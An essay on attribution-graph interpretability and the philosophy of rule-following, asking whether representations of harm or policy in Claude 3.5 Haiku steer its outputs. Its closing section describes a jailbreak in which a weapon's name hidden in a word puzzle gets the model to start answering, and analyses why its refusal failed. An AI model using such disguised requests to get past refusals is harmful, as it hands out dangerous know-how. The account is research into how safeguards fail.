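# Attribution-graph evidence that goals and norms represented inside language models steer their outputs

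## How attribution graphs are built and tested

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a large language model produced one word of its output. Most nodes stand for concepts active inside the model at that moment, such as "Texas" or "a request for something dangerous". Numbers on the edges measure how much each node contributed to the next one and to the output word. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

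Developers train a language model on text rather than writing the rules it follows. Training produces billions of numbers, and people can observe their joint effect but can't simply read it off the numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the mechanism. Using attribution graphs, researchers in this field have found representations that look like goals and norms, such as a representation that a request is harmful, of the word that a line of verse is going to end on, or of a goal deliberately trained into a model. These findings matter for philosophy as well as engineering, because some theories of responsibility depend on whether an agent's conduct comes from values the agent endorses, which raises the question of whether anything inside a language model even resembles conduct coming from a value. That would be a causal claim, and how well attribution graphs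 support it depends on how researchers draw and check them.

### Inside a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and produces one new token at a time. One small research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied also has a special token for capital letters, so it writes "DAG" as that token followed by "dag".

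For every token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token itself (its embedding). Each layer in turn adds something to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that whatever a layer adds remains in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine how probable each token is as the next one.

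A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, called the attention pattern, and copies information across in proportion to those weights. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", attention brings any information about Dallas to the final word, where the model has to produce the answer. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of many neurons. Roughly, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its own vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

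### Features instead of neurons

Researchers gave up on neurons as the unit of analysis because they found that most are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds to several unrelated things. Listing a model's active neurons therefore wouldn't show what the model was representing. This reasoning has since been disputed (see "How far the graphs can be trusted").

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This works because most concepts are absent from most texts, and it would more or less fail if concepts were active all the time. In the simplest case, two concepts share a single number, which the first pushes up and the second pushes down. A decoder that reads only the positive part recovers the first concept, and one that reads only the negative part recovers the second. They go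 wrong only when both concepts occur together, which is rare. Shi and colleagues show that as the two concepts become rarer, a decoder with this kind of cut-off recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each. The drawback of superposition is interference, since concepts whose directions overlap leak into one another's readings.

Shi and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network could give every concept its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and still have neurons that respond to several concepts, because those directions do not line up with the neurons.

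Either way, the solution is to look for directions rather than neurons. A feature here means a direction in a model's internal activity, found by a trained tool, that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. People label features by looking at the texts on which each one is most active and the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, while those in late layers tend to promote particular outputs and get labels like "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are the most abstract and take the most work to label.

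The labels that researchers give features are approximate. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of a feature is still fuzzy. Ameisen and colleagues report mislabelling features even in two-digit addition, where researchers can check a feature against every problem. Working only from text examples, they labelled one feature "a sum ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They infer that labels are harder to trust for features of less clearly defined concepts, such as refusal.

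### Building a replacement for the MLP layers

Transcoders find the features used in attribution graphs. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, and training penalises having many of them active at once. Each unit is a feature with an encoder vector, which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the output. For a given input, the feature's activation is the match between its encoder vector and the residual stream, set to zero if the match is below a threshold. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits before the Anthropic papers did.

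An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes the activity an MLP produces. Like a transcoder, it yields features, but to find out how a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next, a researcher has to trace the effect through the MLP in between, whose nonlinear behaviour changes with every input. A transcoder avoids this problem because it imitates the MLP and takes its place.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. They trained all the features together to minimize the summed squared difference between predicted and true MLP outputs while keeping few features active. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains the reason for this design. Layer-by-layer transcoders would represent a concept that persists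 through ten layers as ten near-copies of a feature, and the graph would show a chain of them for a single concept. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", layer-by-layer transcoders gave Ameisen and colleagues a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed to features in the first layer. They also report that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other through successive layers in the layer-by-layer graph. If the real model does that too, the cross-layer graph hides it.

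The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The total is the size of the transcoder, not a count of the concepts in Haiku. The transcoder's imitation of Haiku was far from perfect, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder and leaving everything else unchanged produces a replacement model, which is a more readable copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from an 18-layer research model, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. The replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's in half of these cases. That is impressive for a model whose MLPs have been replaced, but it isn't enough to explain what the original did on a given prompt, because small errors in early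 layers grow in later ones.

For each prompt, researchers make a corrected copy of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and position. They add each difference back in as an error node, which shows how much the features missed. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs of its own and no interpretation.

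They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, along with the scaling factors that keep the model's vectors at a reasonable size. With these corrections, the copy reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Because attention is fixed, a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later tried to fill this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

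### What an edge measures

Once attention and scaling are fixed, the only nonlinear step left between one feature and another is the threshold on each feature. Up to that threshold, influence is a matter of multiplying and adding. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source node s to a target node t as

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

Here Aₛ→ₜ is the number on the edge, and aₛ is the source feature's activation on this prompt. The effective weight wₛ→ₜ is how much the target's input would rise per unit of the source's activation, counting every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention that doesn't pass through a third feature. Edges can be negative. In the graph for a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features raise the score of "basketball" and lower the score of "football".

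The effective weight comes from three ingredients. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists them for the simpler layer-by-layer case, where

wₛ→ₜ = (decoder vector of s)ᵀ · J · (encoder vector of t)

The decoder vector is what the source adds to the residual stream, and the encoder vector is what the target responds to. The Jacobian, J, is a matrix describing how the fixed parts of the model carry a small change from the source's location to the target's. For a cross-layer feature, one sums this product over each layer below the target to which the source contributes.

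This definition makes the edges arriving at feature t sum exactly to hₜ, the feature's total input before the threshold. Nothing is missing from the sum because the error nodes account for whatever the features do not explain. This holds only for the local replacement model and only for the prompt being analysed. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by researchers from five organisations, compare a graph to an execution trace because it can show how a model added 57 and 39 without giving the procedure for adding any two numbers.

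A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model continues the prompt "A good kitchen knife is very" with "sharp", and only three features matter. The "knife" feature is active at the word "knife" with strength 4, and the "very" feature is active at the last word with strength 2. The "say sharp" feature sits in a later layer at the last word and has a threshold of 1.5.

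| Source | Target | Activation | Effective weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "knife" | "say sharp" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "very" | "say sharp" | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| error node | "say sharp" | – | – | 0.4 |
| "knife" | score of "sharp" | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "say sharp" | score of "sharp" | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The input to "say sharp" is 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.0. That is above the threshold, so the feature is active with strength 3.0 and adds 3.6 to the score of "sharp". "Knife" adds another 0.4 directly, for a total of 4.0.

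Removing "very" lowers the input to "say sharp" to 2.4, which is still above the threshold, and the score falls from 4.0 to 3.28. This drop matches the edges, since "very" supplied a fifth of the input to a feature that supplied nine tenths of the score, and 18 percent of 4.0 is 0.72. Removing "knife" lowers the score by the full 4.0, although by the same calculation "knife" accounts for only 70 percent of the score, or 2.8. Without "knife", the input to "say sharp" is only 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the feature shuts off. An edge measures what a source contributed, which can differ from the effect of removing that source. Shi and colleagues make the same point formally. The formula is conditional on the target being active, so it cannot establish that the source made it active.

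### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs are enormous. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and most of them hardly matter.

To find the ones that do, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's total influence on the output, both direct and indirect. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the edges into any node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. (The 18 and 70 percent above are influences calculated this way.) They then keep enough of the most influential nodes to cover about 80 percent of the total influence, and enough of the edges between them to cover about 98 percent. In the knife example, the influences are 0.9 for "say sharp", 0.7 for "knife", 0.18 for "very" and 0.12 for the error node. The first two make up 84 percent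 of the sum, so the other two would be removed.

Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand as a compromise. For one prompt about an acronym, the standard setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features rather than from errors or pruned material. A more generous setting raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes to interpret.

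Several features in a pruned graph often play the same role, so in the last step researchers manually group them into one box. For example, the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features in the graph respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Researchers group these features because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three feed the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could handle every case. The diagrams in the published case studies, with half a dozen labelled boxes and arrows between them, therefore depend partly on researchers' judgement. They are also slow to make. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a few hours of work per circuit, for prompts of only tens of words.

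### Testing a graph by intervention

A finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test this hypothesis by intervening in the original.

An intervention raises, lowers or swaps a feature's activation in the original model and records what changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the procedure for layer-by-layer transcoders. Researchers subtract the feature's original activation from the desired one, multiply the difference by the feature's decoder vector, add the result to the MLP output at that layer, and let the model continue running. Cross-layer features contribute to many layers, and adding the change at each layer in turn risks counting it twice, since the change at layer 2 may already have altered layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the altered MLP outputs once for a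 chosen range of layers, hold them fixed, and let the model run freely after that range. This makes some of the effects on intermediate features nearly automatic, so the change in the model's actual output is the better evidence.

Setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the output, so researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working when the features are zeroed. However, using negative values can put the model into a state it would never reach on ordinary text.

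The standard example is a prompt that takes two steps to complete. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might have done the same, or it might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin from a similar sentence in its training text.

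The graph had a path of the first kind. "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features. Features for the idea of a capital, some active only on the English word and others on its equivalents in several languages, fed a "say a capital" group. The "Texas" features and the "say a capital" group both fed "say Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they ran any interventions. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, activity in "Texas" and "say Austin" fell, while "say a capital" was largely unaffected. Inhibiting the "capital" features instead reduced activity in "say a capital" and left "Texas" about where it was. If pushing features to negative values merely damaged the model, one would expect everything downstream to suffer, whichever group they pushed. The outputs were also consistent with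 specific effects, since the model named capitals of other states when "Dallas" was inhibited and gave completions that were not capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

In the most telling experiment, Lindsey and colleagues swapped one state for another. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features, and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". A stored link from Dallas to Austin cannot account for that answer. Some later part of the model must produce the capital of whatever state is represented, and it evidently does so whether the model inferred the state or researchers inserted it. The swap does not show how much such a link contributes when nobody intervenes. Similar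 swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a hint that those features fit the circuit less naturally.

Some interventions give results that are harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one set of features that handles the last digits and another that handles the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. This would fit a simple explanation in which the model kept the tens digit of the correct answer, 95, and added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to be skeptical of such explanations.

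The Dallas result has also been found in Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker model from Google whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing graphs of such models and changing their feature values. In their joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say the library showed "Texas" features in Gemma-2 2B becoming active before "say Austin" features, again with shortcut paths running straight from Dallas to Austin.

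## The difference between consulting a standard and following an association

The Dallas experiment showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer depended on a representation of Texas. That representation concerns a fact about the world, which nobody has to comply with, but several in the cases that follow concern norms or goals. Finding that one of these affects the output doesn't show that the model is applying the norm.

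A language model can produce the same output by consulting a standard or by following an association. A standard is a norm, policy or goal against which one can judge a possible output fitting or unfitting. An association is a learned link by which one representation makes an output more likely without the model applying any standard. Suppose a shop's chatbot, instructed to allow returns within 30 days, refuses to refund a lamp bought 45 days ago. The model may have compared the 45 days with the 30, in which case it used the policy as a standard. But if its training text contained many conversations in which a refusal followed the mention of a returns policy, it may have learned an association that makes a refusal more likely whenever someone mentions a policy, however recent the purchase.

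### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Philosophers of language argued about a similar problem half a century ago, because people speak grammatically without being able to say what rules they follow. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English that count exactly the same sentences as well formed, one modelled on Latin and the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up speaking alike. In Quine's terms, both grammars fit every boy's speech because they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it, because it is a cause of how they speak.

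Behavior can fit a rule without being guided by it. Falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies, as Quine points out, and a chatbot that refuses every refund fits the 30-day policy whenever the customer is late. Quine's condition for guidance is strict, since the speaker must know the rule and be able to state it. The ability to state a rule is little evidence of guidance in language models, which can state almost any rule of grammar or conduct, including rules that had no part in producing what they wrote.

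Noam Chomsky and his followers proposed something in between, in which native speakers heed rules they cannot state. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show that a speaker was implicitly following one grammar and not another that allows the same sentences. Asking the speaker would not settle it, since linguists themselves did not yet know what the question meant. The evidence had to come from how speakers are disposed to behave, beyond which sentences they accept. Quine suggested looking at which transformations or inferences they are ready to make.

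An internal cause is also not enough to make behavior that fits a rule count as following it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes the philosopher Jay Rosenberg's example of a pigeon that trainers have conditioned to peck at a key in certain circumstances. Something in the pigeon causes it to peck in a way that fits a rule, but in Rosenberg's view the pigeon still hasn't learned to behave according to a rule, since the rule's requirement is not why it pecks. The worry is that the chatbot's outputs might likewise fit a rule without being produced because the rule requires them.

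### A hundred dispositions or twenty shared states

In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed evidence of roughly the sort that Quine had asked for. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) sets out and criticises the proposal. Evans imagined a language of 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald.

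One theory of this language lists the 100 meanings. Another has 21 axioms, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how to combine them. The two theories assign the same meanings, so both fit anyone who speaks the language, but Evans treated them as rival claims about what goes on inside the speaker. On the list theory, the speaker has 100 separate dispositions, each with its own underlying state. On the compositional theory, the speaker has 20 states, one per word. Two of these states help explain the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps explain the reactions to ten sentences.

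These claims predict different patterns of learning and loss. A speaker with shared states who has met "a" and "F" in other sentences should understand "Fa" on first hearing it, while a speaker with 100 separate dispositions would have to learn it separately. If an injury destroys one of the 100 dispositions, that speaker loses the ability to understand one sentence. A speaker with shared states would lose ten sentences if the injury destroyed the state for "a", and nineteen if it destroyed the states for both "a" and "F".

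Wright accepts that such data would be highly significant but doubts that they would favour the compositional theory as a theory of meaning. One could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single brain state plays a part in the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". That would describe the causes equally well without crediting the state with any content. Wright also notes that Evans's account has 20 states for 21 axioms, so nothing in the speaker corresponds to the rule for combining words. The first objection also applies to attribution graphs. A graph may show that one feature contributes to many refusals, but the claim that the feature represents harmfulness needs separate evidence.

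Evans denied that the shared states were beliefs. He wrote that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide can refuse it, warn friends, serve it to an enemy, or take a spoonful a day to build up immunity, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid the soup can only avoid it. The state for "a" is closer to the rat's, since it only helps the speaker understand sentences containing "a". Evans called having such states "tacit knowledge", but he meant much less by this than knowing a rule and applying it to a decision.

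Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, showed in 1987 that patterns of loss can suggest shared states where there are none. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells his counterexample. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells working, and when the supply fails, the speaker loses every sentence with a given name or every sentence with a given predicate. A speaker with 20 shared states would show the same losses, but here the nutrients have nothing to do with what any cell stores. Davies therefore looked at revision as well as loss. Suppose "a" comes to name Harry instead of John. With a shared state, one change should update all ten sentences containing "a", whereas a speaker who stores each meaning separately has to correct ten entries.

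The 2020 essay suggests that someone could invent a nutrient story to match revision too, and it concludes that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge of any kind. Even if that is right, revision is much better evidence than loss, because many kinds of damage could wipe out ten sentences together, but very few changes would give all ten the correct new meaning.

Davies later put the idea more generally. If several transitions from input to output share a pattern, one can ask whether a single mechanism, a "causal common factor", produces them all. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies this to language models. Her example is a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network has memorised each sentence with its answer, altering one memorised link should change only one answer, but if a common factor handles every sentence about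 the Eiffel Tower, altering that factor should change all of those answers. Budding cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Budding calls such evidence convincing but preliminary.

Davies doubted that neural networks could have common factors of this kind. A network's activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared property to trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that inputs with similar meanings need only produce similar activity, as they do in modern models. A more direct reply is that the same feature can be active for both phrases while the rest of the activity differs.

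### Measuring a gate

Shared states show that a model has some general machinery, but not how a standard and a fact combine. Suppose researchers have found one feature for the chatbot's returns policy and another for the lateness of the customer's request. Each might push towards refusal independently. Or the policy feature might act as a gate, meaning that it determines whether, or how strongly, the lateness feature affects later computation. Lateness would then count against the refund only because there was a policy.

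To tell these apart, researchers can switch each representation on and off and record the output in all four combinations. Let s be 1 when the standard is on and 0 when it is off, let f do the same for the fact, and write y(s,f) for the output. The interaction is

I = y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0)

Regrouping the terms makes the meaning clearer:

I = [y(1,1) − y(1,0)] − [y(0,1) − y(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the fact when the standard is on, and the second is its effect when the standard is off. If the fact has the same effect in both conditions, I is zero and there is no gate.

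Two small circuits with invented numbers show the difference. Each outputs a score, the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", which starts at −3. In the additive circuit, the standard and the fact each add 2 to the score. In the threshold circuit, they each send 2 to an intermediate feature with a threshold of 3. Neither can activate the feature alone, but together they activate it with strength 4, and it adds 4 to the score. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, a score of y gives "No" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ).

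| Standard | Fact | Additive: score | Additive: probability of "No" | Threshold: score | Threshold: probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −3 | 5% | −3 | 5% |
| on | off | −1 | 27% | −3 | 5% |
| off | on | −1 | 27% | −3 | 5% |
| on | on | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| Interaction | | 0 | 24 points | 4 | 68 points |

The circuits give identical outputs when both representations are on or both are off, so only the middle rows, where just one is on, distinguish them. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, usually one in which both representations are active, so it is not enough for this comparison on its own.

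In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections in language models in a similar way. Their AND gate needs all of its inputs, their OR gate needs only one, and their ADDER gate sums them. For two inputs that each count as 1, the interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. They tested this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by removing either one or two connections into the same component. At AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. At OR gates, removing one did very little damage, and at ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one.

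Researchers can miss a gate if they intervene in only one direction. Methods that remove single inputs from a working circuit find AND and ADDER gates but do not recover OR gates completely, because the remaining input is enough to keep an OR gate active. Methods that restore single inputs to a disrupted circuit find OR and ADDER gates, but restoring one input of an AND gate has no effect while the other is still missing.

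In the table, the additive circuit has no interaction in its scores but an interaction of 24 percentage points in its probabilities, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 100 percent. If the same circuit had started at 1 instead of −3, the probabilities would have been 73, 95, 95 and 99 percent, and the interaction would have reversed sign, to about −18 points. The conversion can also hide a real gate in the probabilities. If the threshold circuit had started at 6, the probability of "No" would already have been 99.75 percent, and the gate could have added almost nothing, although the interaction in the scores would still be 4.

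Psychologists have the same difficulty with questionnaires and yes-or-no outcomes. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call an interaction removable if it appears or disappears with the choice of scale, and they list floor and ceiling effects among the causes. Logits are the better scale for claims about a circuit, because contributions from different features add up there before the nonlinear conversion to probabilities. Researchers should compare two logits, as in the table, since raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability. Even then, a small interaction may mean little, because an intervention in the original model can change the attention and scaling factors that a graph holds fixed, and either change could make the effects of two features depend on each other.

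A large interaction in the logits would establish a gate but not a standard. In the kitchen-knife example from the previous section, the word "very" added 0.72 to the score of "sharp" when the "knife" feature was on and nothing when it was off, so I is 0.72. This does not show that the model was consulting knives as a norm. Any detector of a conjunction gives a result like this, including one that responds to "hot" followed by "dog". The formula is also symmetric in s and f, so it cannot show which of the two representations is the standard and which is the fact.

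### Five tests

The table's five tests for whether a language model consults a standard are assembled from these authors' arguments, with the shop's chatbot as the example. None of the authors proposes such a set.

| Test | Question | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Causal use | Does changing the representation of the standard change the output? | Refuse less often when researchers suppress the policy features |
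| Interaction | Does the effect of the fact depend on the standard? | Treat 45 days as too late only while the policy features are active |
| Common cause | Does one state serve many instances, including ones absent from training? | Use the same features for lamps, shoes and a product that went on sale yesterday |
| Swap | With the same facts, does a different standard produce the verdict that fits it? | Grant the refund when the limit is 60 days |
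| Correction | Does the model detect and repair a departure from the standard? | Withdraw a refund that it has wrongly begun to offer |

Causal use is Quine's requirement that a rule be among the causes of the behaviour it guides. Associations also cause behaviour, so they pass this test easily. Failing it is informative only if researchers have looked for backup mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that the inputs to an OR gate, any one of which can activate it, almost always perform the same function. A model that lost one of two policy features might therefore refuse as firmly as before.

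The common-cause test comes from Evans and Davies. The untrained instances matter because a long enough list of cases can match a rule on every case it contains. Davies's nutrients also have a counterpart in language models. A model's scaling factors contribute to every refusal, and disrupting them would damage all the refusals together, but they carry no information about refunds. Researchers can guard against mistaking such a shared cause for a standard by checking that an intervention leaves unrelated outputs unchanged.

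The swap test extends Davies's idea of revision and is the test that most directly separates a standard from an association. A learned link between returns policies and refusals would produce a refusal under a 60-day policy as well as a 30-day one. A model that applies the limit should allow a return after 20 days and refuse one after 70 days under both policies. Its answer should depend on the policy only for purchases between 30 and 60 days old. A collection of separate links could still reproduce this pattern for familiar numbers, so the test is more convincing with limits and dates that are unlikely to have occurred together in training.

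The easiest way to swap a standard is to rewrite the prompt, but this also changes the words the model has read, which can influence its output without functioning as instructions. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these effects. The researchers told models that certain rare bigrams, or two-part sequences, were the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story of about 20 sentences in it. In a comparison condition, the prompt contained the same bigrams but did not present them as a rule. In four of the five models, the researchers could reliably distinguish stories written under the rule from outputs produced after exposure alone, even without cleaning the text first. Exposure alone still had a detectable effect in every model. Swapping the internal representation, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California,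 avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same.

Correction is the most demanding of the five. Wright distinguishes an intention from a mere disposition partly by whether the subject can make misguided attempts, see other ways of reaching the goal, and change course. Someone who intends to catch a train can go to the wrong platform, notice, and run to the right one, whereas a disposition either has its effect or doesn't. To test the chatbot, researchers could insert the words "Yes, we can refund that" at the start of its reply and let it continue. If it then withdraws the offer, they would need to repeat the experiment with a 60-day policy, under which the offer is correct and should stand. Withdrawing the offer under both policies would show only a tendency to retract refund offers, whatever the policy.

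## Refusing a harmful request

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it declines to write one for cleaning with both. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The request for both doesn't mention the danger, so the model must rely on something it learned in training to treat it as harmful. Lindsey and colleagues used this prompt to study how refusal works. Unlike the Dallas prompt, this prompt involves a norm, because Anthropic trained the model to decline harmful requests.

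### From two chemicals to a refusal

An attribution graph explains only one of the many tokens in a refusal. Haiku learned to begin its refusals with "I apologize" during fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers shape the assistant's behavior. Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced the graph back from the first "I", as a proxy for the initial decision to refuse.

The path begins with features for the words "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", which feed features for the dangers of mixing these and related household products. The danger features feed harmful-request features, which are active when a user asks the assistant for something dangerous or improper, whatever the topic. The path then runs through a group labelled "Assistant should refuse" to a group that promotes "I" as the first word of a refusal. The boundaries between these last groups are fuzzy. Assistant features,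 which are active when the text is a dialogue between a human and an AI assistant, also support the refusal.

The graph also contains features that represent the assistant warning the user, but both the assistant features and the refusal features inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that heavy training towards the standard apology causes this inhibition, since a warning would otherwise be a sensible reply.

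To test the graph, they suppressed one group of features at a time and let the model write its most probable reply.

| Features suppressed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Complies, but eventually adds a warning |
| Harmful request | Reads more like a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant dialogue | Opens at once with a warning, in capitals, not to mix the two |

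Suppressing the danger features also reduced activity in the refusal chain and in the warning features, as the graph predicted. The model gave its late warning because its reply contained the words "bleach" and "ammonia", where the researchers had suppressed nothing.

The second intervention is the most informative. Without the harmful-request features, the model stopped refusing but wrote a safety announcement, so the danger features do more than trigger an apology. Evans's test for a belief was whether it could serve many distinct projects. The danger features meet this test only slightly, since the refusal and the announcement both discourage the same thing.

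The third result suggests that the assistant features act as a gate on refusal, because the same danger led to a refusal when they were active and to a warning when they were suppressed. The two chemicals behave like the inputs to an AND gate, since Haiku wrote an advertisement when asked about either one alone and refused when asked about both. It would also respond this way if it had memorised the pair as dangerous. These results are also single replies to a single prompt, so they show a mechanism that Haiku can use but not how often it does.

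### Evidence from other harmful prompts

The harmful-request features' label would be too broad if they mattered only for bleach and ammonia. Lindsey and colleagues looked for a wider role in two ways. The first used global weights, which estimate how strongly one feature drives another independently of any particular prompt. These weights linked a harmful-request feature to earlier features for specific harms, including assassination and blackmail, that were not tied to conversations with an assistant, and to refusal features in later layers.

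For the second check, they drew attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public set of requests for testing refusals, and ranked features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and strong global weights connected these features to one another. Their decoder vectors grouped loosely by meaning into several clusters. These results are evidence against a single refusal switch, and the overlap across prompts suggests shared states of the kind Evans and Davies looked for.

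Wright's objection still applies, because a harmful-request feature might represent harmfulness or might only respond to many separately learned triggers. To tell which, researchers would need to test the model on a kind of harm that training had never paired with a refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning, they suggest, then connects the features for these harms to general harmful-request features, which trigger refusal. They point out that the features for specific harms are active mostly on ordinary text, while the general ones are typically active in dialogues with an assistant. They also found very few refusal features when they trained their feature-finding tool on pretraining text alone, but this is weak support, since a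 tool trained on text with few refusals would find few refusal features whatever the model had learned.

### A disguised request

The same paper examines a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. The user asked for instructions for making a weapon but hid the weapon's name in a word puzzle. Haiku refuses when a user asks the question openly. The graph for the open request shows that features for the weapon and features for "make" together activate features that represent making that weapon. These lead to the harmful-request features, which lead to refusal.

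Given the puzzle, the model wrote out the weapon's name and began to answer. The graph shows that several parts of the circuit each promoted a fragment of the name, and that these fragments were combined only in the output. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model did not represent the full name until it had written it.

Once the name was in the text, features for the topic and for a request for instructions became active, but features combining the two did not. The researchers found two plausible candidates for these combined features among those related to harmful requests or refusal, but they were active at only about 30 and 10 percent of their level for the open request. The researchers infer that attention failed to combine the topic and the request.

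They tested this by activating one of the joined features at the position of the weapon's name. This activated the harmful-request features, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating topic features instead never made refusal the most likely reply at any strength they tried, and raised its probability from a negligible level to at most 6 percent.

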